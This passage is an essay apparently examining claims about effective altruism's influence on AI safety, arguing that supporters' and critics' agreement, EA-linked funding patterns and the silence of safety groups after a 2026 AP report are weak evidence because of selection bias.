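EA's supporters and critics now agree that it is powerful. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that the movement was "really influencing the world". The Stanford Review credits it with turning one security incident into a national campaign. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sides gain from exaggerating EA's influence, which helps charities attract donors and investigations attract readers.

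Coefficient Giving supplies most AI safety funding, so critics who search for EA-linked money will find it in much of the field, whether or not anyone coordinated anything. To show that these links produced the campaign, the Stanford Review would have needed to compare groups that have EA donors with similar groups that don't, and find that they behaved differently. Few similar groups without EA donors exist. Lists of people harmed by FTX can be selective in much the same way, because someone who starts from the movement's angriest posts will find plenty of damage but miss the people who carried on.

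People who left quietly are missing from the insiders' and critics' accounts, and from the surveys. A researcher who turned down a safety fellowship because of Bankman-Fried could not say so publicly without creating the association they had avoided. The few who do write publicly tend to still care enough about EA to argue with it.

Safety groups have had another reason to stay silent since September 2026. The Associated Press's account of the federal testing centre relies on two former officials who withheld their names to protect colleagues still working there. A safety group that has lost a meeting or a contract in Washington and hopes to get another has just as much reason to say nothing. The lack of public complaints from such groups is what one would expect whether none of them had lost anything or several had.
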